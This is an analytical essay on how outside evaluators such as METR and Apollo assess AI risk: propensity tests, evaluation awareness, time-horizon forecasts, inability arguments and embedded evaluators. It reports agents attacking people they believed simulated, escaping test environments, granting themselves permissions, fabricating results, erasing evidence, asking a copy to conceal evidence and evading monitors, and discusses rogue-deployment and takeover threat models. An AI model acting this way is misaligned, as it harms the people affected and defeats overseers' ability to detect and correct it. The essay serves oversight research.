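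One possible excuse for a bad result is that the model attacked because it correctly believed nothing around it was real. The institute thinks this may have driven some of Astra's behaviour. If that belief explained all of the behaviour, the simulation would be much weaker evidence of what Astra would do in the real world.

The July incident makes that excuse less reassuring, because Mythos 5 wrote that the real people it was attacking were simulated. A model that attacks only people it believes are simulated can still harm real people if it is wrong. In four incidents in Anthropic's own testing, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

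Mythos 5's mistakes also seem to have favoured the conclusion that was convenient for it. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification from the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated.

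Evaluators should distinguish between a model believing that its surroundings are fake and suspecting that someone is testing its alignment. A model that believes its surroundings are fake can see an attack as harmless, but in the institute's experiments, suspecting an alignment test generally led models not to attack. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the follow-up to the July incident, and the researchers think its improvement over earlier Anthropic models may be partly because it suspected an alignment test more often. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

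### How much weight the results deserve

When METR assessed the internal agents at four companies, it put little weight on propensity benchmarks or synthetic demonstrations of misalignment, which are artificial set-ups made to show a model misbehaving. It relied more on incidents reported publicly or by the companies, and on cheating in its own tasks. It also considered what the companies' training rewarded, the companies' attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and the absence of some kinds of evidence.

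METR's progress report mentions this choice only in a parenthesis and does not argue for it. The results above suggest why an evaluator might make it, since one sentence can change a rate more than sixfold and models increasingly recognise tests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it, but it knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An assessor who gave artificial scenarios more weight might have reached a more alarming conclusion.

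Evidence from incidents also has weaknesses. Evaluators learn only about the incidents that developers notice and agree to share, and they often don't know how many uneventful runs there were for each one. They also can't safely wait for a model to attack someone before studying whether it would.

The institute argues that propensity tests let researchers look for such behaviour before release, repeat it safely and find out what changes it. Its Astra simulation was based on incidents, which partly answers the objection that such scenarios are invented. But a test modelled on past failures may miss new ones. Help Net Security reports that the institute calls detecting failures that earlier models never showed an urgent and open technical question.

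Chance discoveries in capability tests may also become rarer. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute ran a later hacking test of both Astra models without internet access. This precaution was sensible, but it also kept the agents from reaching outside targets like those they attacked in July.

Propensity tests are better at showing that a model will do something in some circumstances, and at comparing those circumstances, than at estimating how often it will do it. They are weakest when a developer uses a clean result to argue that a model is safe. An evaluator could make a clean result more informative by reporting how it varied with the wording of the instructions, and the rate in runs where the model gave no sign of suspecting a test. OpenAI reported results from such runs for its coding simulation, and Astra still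 had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra improved only because it recognised tests, although the calculation cannot exclude suspicions that the models did not write down.

### Why less visible misbehaviour could be a worse sign

METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught overt misconduct in GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already gave some grounds for this worry, since they included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

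GPT-6 Astra fits the pattern in some respects. It received about half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI's coding simulation, but its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately less. Astra may still be better behaved in most settings, as OpenAI believes, but these changes would also make any misbehavior harder to notice.

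METR's argument is useful only if some evidence could distinguish real improvement from concealment. Otherwise, an evaluator could treat more misbehaviour as dangerous and less as suspicious, and no result could count as good news. A fall in misbehaviour would be more reassuring if monitors still caught planted misconduct as often as before, and if the fall was just as large in settings that the model had no reason to think were tests. Astra gives some cause for concern on the first point, because it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out sabotage.

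## Getting from a score to a statement about risk

In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that takeover risk from OpenAI's agents over the next six months was very low. Several steps connect the two, and only some of them rest on measurement. METR's reasoning amounts to six premises:

1. Codex-Max has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, and the tests did not badly underestimate it.
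2. The time horizons of OpenAI's models have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for years, and will keep to that trend for six months.
3. Even on a pessimistic reading of the trend, no OpenAI agent will have a time horizon above 20 hours in that period.
4. Agents rarely do as well at real work as they do on benchmarks.
5. An agent would need more ability and reliability than a 20-hour time horizon implies, either to speed up AI researchers tenfold or to replicate and survive outside human control.
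6. A takeover would probably require one of those two abilities.

This is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

### The six-month extrapolation

METR calculated its forecast with the same kind of bootstrap that produces its confidence intervals. Each random resample of the data gave estimates of Codex-Max's time horizon and of how fast OpenAI models' time horizons had been growing. METR then projected that growth forward.

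It started the projection 60 days before the model's release, to allow for earlier use inside OpenAI. In symbols, each resample gives a forecast

$$H(d) = H_0 \cdot 2^{(d+60)/D}$$

where *d* is the number of days since release, *H*₀ is the time horizon of Codex-Max and *D* is the doubling time in days. With a four-month doubling time, the 60-day shift alone raises the forecast by about 41%.

For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the forecasts, the value that only one resample in forty exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes. The table uses a simplified calculation to show where a number of that size comes from. It combines the central estimate for Codex-Max and the top of its confidence interval with the two doubling times in METR's original paper, and gives the resulting forecasts for mid-April, 150 days after release.

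| Starting time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 5.3 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 5 hours 50 minutes | 11.6 hours | 19.2 hours |

METR's bound is well above both forecasts made from the central estimate. Reaching it requires a high starting point, unusually fast growth, or some of each.

METR's report is dated 19 November, so six months later is 19 May. If the time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes applied to 1 April and then doubled every three months, it would reach about 19.3 hours by 19 May. METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to give less than 20 hours and used that as its working bound, based partly on confidential information from OpenAI.

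METR calls the 97.5th percentile a "within-model" bound, meaning that it covers uncertainty about the past trend but assumes that the trend continues. So METR was not estimating a 2.5% chance of a more capable agent. METR also noted that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

### How the forecast compares with later models

METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, so nobody can simply compare later scores with the forecast. On the new suite, the time horizon of Codex-Max itself was nearly half as long again as METR had first reported, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only about a tenth. Converted at those two rates, the 13-hour-25-minute bound becomes roughly 15 to 20 hours. METR's figures on the new suite were:

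| Model | Developer | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
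| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | April 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

The forecast covered only OpenAI's models. It held for the ones METR measured, as the highest figure for any of them is less than half the converted bound. This is a fairly weak success, since METR designed the bound to be hard to exceed.

The published scores also have gaps at the end of the period, where the test would be hardest. METR had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Published scores cannot test the forecast for models that OpenAI used only internally.

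The forecast was about OpenAI, so Anthropic's models bear on it only indirectly. Mythos may have exceeded the converted bound, but METR's suite could not measure it reliably. If it did, the forecast about OpenAI would not be refuted, but the same confidence about the whole industry would have been misplaced. A government asking whether *any* developer might soon build a dangerous agent would have needed a forecast based on the fastest developer.

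METR's assumption about reliability turned out to be cautious. It had expected 80% time horizons to be about a quarter as long as the 50% ones, but they were between a sixth and an eighth as long for the three later OpenAI models and about a tenth as long for Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks agents could complete half the time became much longer, but the tasks they could complete 80% of the time lengthened more slowly. This supports METR's claim that agents were not yet reliable enough.

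None of these scores directly tests the conclusion about risk. Even with a correct forecast of time horizons, METR could have underestimated the risk if dangerous activities require less ability than it assumed.

### Which premises rest on measurement

| Premise | Main basis | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability | Measurement, plus OpenAI's assurances | Poor elicitation, sandbagging, or a model beyond the suite's range |
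| Continuing trend | Past growth measured, continuation judged | A breakthrough, more computing power, or AI speeding up AI research |
| 20-hour bound | Calculation and confidential information | An error in either of the premises above |
| Weaker performance in real work | Some measurement, mostly experience | Agents that are better at a dangerous activity than at the test tasks |
| Ability needed to be dangerous | Judgement | A way to succeed with less reliability |
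| No other route to takeover | Judgement | Sabotage inside a developer |

The premise about current ability had the most evidence. Even METR's least favourable scoring gave only about 5 hours 15 minutes, but its report does not include a six-month forecast from that figure. If the bound rose in proportion, it would be about 26 hours, above the working bound. A full recalculation could give a different answer, because the same scoring choices would also change earlier models' scores and therefore the growth rate. An evaluator who tests a score under pessimistic assumptions should use the same assumptions when drawing a conclusion from it.

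The trend is harder to defend, because one of the dangers METR was assessing is that AI agents could substantially speed up AI research. Time horizons would then grow faster than they did when people did most of the work. Extrapolating the old rate therefore assumes little of the speed-up that the forecast is supposed to help rule out. Starting from 2 hours 40 minutes, the mid-April forecast is 8.8 hours if time horizons double every four months, but about 29 hours if they double every two months throughout.

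METR has since found signs of an acceleration at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. This makes extrapolating from earlier years a poor way to make new forecasts, though it does not show that the trend failed for OpenAI in the six months after Codex-Max.

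Measuring task difficulty by human completion time also complicates the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast for longer tasks could therefore be too high if it is based on past growth through the easier range. Overestimating would be the safer error in a risk assessment, but the uneven difficulty is another reason not to treat the doubling time as a law.

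The evidence for a gap between benchmarks and real work goes beyond anecdotes. In a study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, METR found little or no gain in productivity from using AI, even on short tasks, when the best models already had time horizons of about an hour. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which Newsroom America notes is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

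But a gap on average isn't enough, because METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A time horizon measured mainly on software tasks is an upper limit on dangerous ability only if agents are no better at the dangerous activity than at software. METR's experience makes this plausible for work that involves dealing with people, but less certain for narrow technical work with quick feedback, such as parts of hacking.

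### How much ability would be dangerous

I think the weakest premise is about how much ability the two dangers require. METR wrote that a time horizon of 20 hours was still below what it considered necessary, but didn't say at what horizon it would start to worry. A model that exceeded 20 hours would break the argument for low risk without showing that the risk was high. An evaluator could avoid this by stating in advance what level would be reassuring and what level would be alarming.

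METR listed five software tasks that it estimated would take an expert more than 20 hours, to show what a model scoring below that level would still fail at. They included rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it and writing an efficient solver for a complicated version of tic-tac-toe. METR had versions of three tasks at various stages of completion, and the other two were hypothetical. None of the five involves earning money, hiding from the police or directing a research programme, so readers have to accept METR's judgement about how the tasks relate to the real dangers.

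METR's argument that rogue replication requires high reliability is convincing if there is only one agent and a single mistake would expose it. A population of agents could survive a higher failure rate. If each copy had a 50% chance of being shut down in a month but set up three new copies first, the number of copies would still grow. Investigators would make this harder, since a method that exposes one copy may expose them all. RepliBench also found that models struggled to set up lasting copies. Even so, an evaluator needs to know how serious each failure would be, which a time horizon does not measure.

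The tenfold speed-up has a different problem, which is that estimates of it depend on whom the evaluator asks. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae. Taken literally, the highest estimates would put Anthropic past METR's threshold. METR considered them very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR's own estimate of a doubling was for the pace at which models improve. Anyone who uses a threshold like "tenfold" needs to say what should be ten times faster and how to measure it.

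Judgement also matters because the argument compares a forecast with a fixed threshold. An error shared by all the human times hardly affects a trend, but it can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, ErnestScribbler's correction for people's failed attempts would raise the April bound to between 17 and 20 hours.

The premise about current ability failed first, although it had the most evidence. By February 2026 METR described its enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in June it had no robust time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR still judged that Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. But its published summary is considerably narrower than the statement about Codex-Max, because it contains no six-month forecast and no finding on rogue replication.

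### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

If a model completes a task once without cheating, it can do that task at least sometimes, but a failure shows only that it failed with the instructions, tools and budget it was given. For example, Codex-Max did far worse with OpenAI's scaffold than with METR's.

Repeated failures put only a loose limit on a model's chance of success. METR made ten attempts at its two long projects, and a model with a 26% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all ten about one time in twenty. Repeating attempts with a bad scaffold also can't show how the model would perform with a good one.

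To argue that a model cannot do something, an evaluator therefore has to make claims about the quality of the search. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a standard inability argument requires:

- A red team, a group that plays the attacker, identifies ways in which users or AI systems could cause unacceptable outcomes.
- It designs simpler proxy tasks that a system would have to be able to do in order to carry out those plans.
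- The system fails the proxy tasks even after further training on them, and that training is good enough to bring out the abilities in question.
- The system will still be unable to do the tasks after any learning or modification while it is in use.
- The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the users and AI systems it is imitating.

METR's case for Codex-Max meets only part of this standard. METR used its suite as the proxy tasks and the six-month forecast to allow for later improvements, but its report doesn't describe training the model further on the tasks. Instead, METR relied on its own scaffold and on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. That was a reasonable substitute while the model seemed far from dangerous, because fine-tuning would have had to produce a very large gain to change the conclusion.

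The last requirement becomes harder to meet as models improve. People can usually think of the plans a weak model might try. If a model were better than its evaluators at finding ways around security, its failure on their proxy tasks would be weaker evidence that it had no other way to cause harm.

### When inability is no longer enough

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm. Capability tests support such arguments by helping to estimate the chance that a model would cause an unacceptable outcome if it schemed. The risk from scheming is then

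$$P(\text{scheming and harm}) = P(\text{scheming}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{scheming})$$

If a scheming model would have only a one in 10,000 chance of causing the harm, the overall risk is at most one in 10,000, even if the model is certain to scheme. If the model is capable enough to succeed half the time, the chance that it schemes must be at most one in 5,000 to keep the overall risk that low.

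Repeating tests cannot establish such a low chance. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a thousand clean runs of that model will all be misleading in the same way.

An inability argument that allows for future progress also stops working before a model becomes dangerous. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold in six, so a model with a time horizon above roughly 7 hours would be on course to pass 20 hours within six months, even with no allowance for error. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The task suite had changed, so the comparison is inexact, but METR could not have repeated its Codex-Max argument for that model without justifying a higher safe level.

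The evaluator then needs evidence that the model will not try to cause harm, or that safeguards would stop it if it did. Safeguards include monitoring agents' actions, limiting what they can access and being able to shut them down. They lower the second factor in the formula, but the evaluator cannot count them in an inability argument, which is supposed to hold even if no human tries to prevent the harm.

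Tests before release provide little of this evidence. Models may recognise when their propensities are being tested, and evaluators who only have API access cannot see whether the developer's monitors cover every internal agent, whether anyone reads the alerts, or how quickly staff could revoke an agent's access. Evaluators have to examine those things inside the company while its agents are working. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* accordingly lists two wider risk assessment exercises, from February to March and from August to October 2026, separately from its evaluations of individual models.

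## Assessing a whole company and its unreleased models

An evaluation just before a model's release comes too late to affect anything the model has already done inside the company. In early November 2026, Anthropic had three new unreleased models, the first of which it had finished training in July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these models were already speeding up Anthropic's work on their successors.

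Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how such a model could do damage by starting a rogue deployment within the company or by tampering with its successor's training. How far either attempt got would depend on the company as well as the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every agent and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

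In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers should be more open about their unreleased models. It accepted that openness can conflict with security, so it asked for specific steps rather than full disclosure: developers should publish how they decide whether to build larger models, disclose dangerous capabilities, and protect staff who report policy violations. By November 2025, METR planned to collect much of the evidence itself. It would assess each company "as an entity" at regular intervals, then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. Regular intervals suit this purpose better than launch dates because a company runs many agents at once and keeps changing its models and safeguards.

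### The pilot of February and March 2026

METR first tried assessing whole companies and their unreleased models in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to their internal models, including the raw chain of thought. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a digest of METR's announcement, the pilot focused on agents intentionally causing harm inside an AI company. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants could then approve the release of non-public evidence.

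METR organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. An agent has the means if it can do the harm, a motive if it might try, and an opportunity if the company's safeguards would let the attempt succeed. METR's evaluations of single models had mostly assessed means. For the pilot, it assessed ability using six benchmarks, four of them its own, as well as the open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of what their agents did at work.

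METR relied heavily on real misbehaviour to assess motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents broke out of restricted test environments, gave themselves unauthorised permissions, and made up results. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that was told to use a particular piece of software but did the work another way and added code to erase the evidence. An Anthropic agent exploited loopholes in its assignment after a programmer told it not to cheat or use workarounds.

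METR rated the incidents on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user had allowed, and on deceptiveness, meaning how much it did to avoid detection. An agent that openly uses a forbidden computer scores high on overreach and low on deceptiveness, while one that does its assigned work badly and lies about it scores the opposite way. The distinction is useful because a developer can limit overreach by restricting an agent's access but needs good monitoring to catch a lie.

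The incidents cannot show which company has the worst agents, because a company that searched hard for misbehaviour and told METR everything it found could easily look worse than one that did neither.

On opportunity, METR found one reason for optimism. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could work through a long chain of dependent steps without writing them down. An agent with a complicated plan would therefore have to put much of it into its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. METR also tested how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading their reasoning could be.

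An outsider with only API access could not have established the point about architecture. But METR still had to trust the companies on some things, including their statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. OpenAI gave a similar assurance about Codex-Max.

The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though some monitors were better than others. METR staff have also worked inside developers to test their monitoring systems, and found weaknesses.

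### What the pilot could rule out

METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Both reassuring findings depend on the company making an effort. An active investigation begins only when someone suspects something, so the conclusion doesn't rule out a small rogue deployment that nobody was looking for. It also doesn't by itself cover an agent that sabotages safety research while doing its assigned work, because the company knows that agent is running.

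METR wrote that the breadth of the pilot let it put an upper limit on its estimate of risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. The pilot improved on the Codex-Max evaluation, in which METR had no good way to examine what agents could do inside OpenAI. This time, METR could combine evidence of what agents could do, how they behaved at work, and who was watching them.

The result went out of date quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring" (quoted in Futurism). The attack on Hugging Face came about four months after the pilot ended. OpenAI had started the agents involved itself, so they do not exactly fit the definition of a rogue deployment, but they acted far outside what it had authorised. Anyone using the spring finding to judge OpenAI's agents that summer would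 have been relying on an assessment of older models.

### METR's proposal for later assessments

In October 2026, METR published a proposal for how developers could work with it to produce better public evidence about loss of control. The proposal divides the problem into alignment, control and AI R&D acceleration (how much AI is speeding up AI research and development).

To assess alignment, METR proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. METR raised the same concern when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, noting that a fall in recorded misbehaviour could mean better concealment. Without knowing what the training rewarded, an evaluator would have little hope of telling concealment from real improvement.

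The control question is whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. A developer needs an answer even if its agents seem well behaved, since the alignment evidence may be wrong.

Acceleration shortens the time that the other two answers remain useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. If a company's models improve twice as fast, an assessment every six months misses about as much change as an annual one used to.

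### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second exercise was narrower than the pilot and studied acceleration at one company, Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That adds up to about 27 weeks of one person's work. As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

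METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main published measurement behind this estimate came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

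Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Human researchers still directed the work, and most of the benefit came from using AI as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

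The unreleased models made a large difference to this result. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so access to the internal models appears to have changed its mind.

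### An answer that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has set a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI lets the company fit two years of research progress into one. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below that threshold, and the confidence interval extends well to either side.

The estimate of 1.9 includes acceleration from every cause, whereas the threshold concerns only what AI contributes. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, slightly further from the threshold. Even so, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from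 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written as part of the same exercise. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

The published numbers are too uncertain to settle the question, and readers cannot see most of the evidence that might. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could publish its conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and disclose whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

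These terms are better than those METR had for Codex-Max, when OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information. They are also better than the terms for a lighter review of another part of Anthropic's report that October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole publication, although it made no redactions.

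McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one for letting only one evaluator see them, especially since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A developer could let a second evaluator read the same material under the same confidentiality terms and publish whether it agreed with the first.

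### The embedded evaluators promised in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, observe how the company decides to use it, and talk to staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do the same.

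Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator six days later. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

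In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but it could still lose business over a harsh report. The update also announced that Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, separately from the study of acceleration. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

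OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. The table compares some of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator and developer | What it will assess | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | METR will publish its results |
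| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with researchers to explain them | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
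| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Mainly findings for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

OpenAI agreed to open a reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and has preliminarily agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

### Testing a developer's claims

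Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about monitoring. One confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use, but records that show no attempts would support it only if the monitors would have noticed one. Apollo therefore needs to test the monitors before it can be much reassured by a lack of alerts. The claim about tests has the same problem, because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested.

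Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around such claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This gives the evaluator a specific target and makes it harder for a developer to answer a bad result with a vague assurance. But Cotra, writing in her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider can cleanly check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

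Apollo's list partly answers Cotra, since it shows that an evaluator and a developer can agree on claims specific enough to test. But it does not solve the measurement problem, because a finding that training did not reward subversion would still depend on someone's judgement of what counts as rewarding subversion. Readers would need to see the evidence to assess that judgement.

### How much access counts as employee-like

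Critics say OpenAI's arrangements give outsiders much less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors has access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have good reason not to contact Apollo.

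Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Without these protections, a reader could not tell a clean result from one in which OpenAI had withheld important evidence.

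OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, said the company was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". He may have a grievance, but he knew how such work went in practice because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

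With wider access, evaluators may have more to examine than they have time for. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that METR's team at Anthropic has six people and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. They would have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests. METR's study of acceleration suggests that a small team can make progress on one well-chosen question, but it is unreasonable to expect six people to notice everything that goes wrong across a company. Whoever commissions such work should ask the team to list what it did not have time to examine.

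### Assessment by consent

Developers still choose whether to take part in these assessments. The spring pilot covered four companies, and the acceleration study covered one. xAI, which has given METR access and tokens for other work, was in neither. An industry-wide assessment is much less informative when some companies stay out. METR cannot know whether they stay out because of cost, security or something they would rather not show.

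The acceleration study is some evidence that a voluntary arrangement can produce unwelcome findings, because METR questioned Anthropic's judgement about its threshold. But the main conclusion suited Anthropic in some ways. Amodei was already arguing that AI was advancing too fast, and ETV Bharat reported that the company was preparing to go public, so news of rapid progress may not have hurt it. A better test would be an assessment that found a developer's safeguards seriously inadequate shortly before an important launch.

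Periodic assessments are particularly vulnerable to a company changing its mind. They must be repeated to stay useful, since the pilot's authors expected its reassuring finding to weaken within months. After a bad half-year, a developer could postpone the next assessment, narrow its scope or cite security concerns, leaving readers with an old result more favorable than the current situation. The White House accord that several developers signed in September commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators, but Tom's Guide points out that it is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

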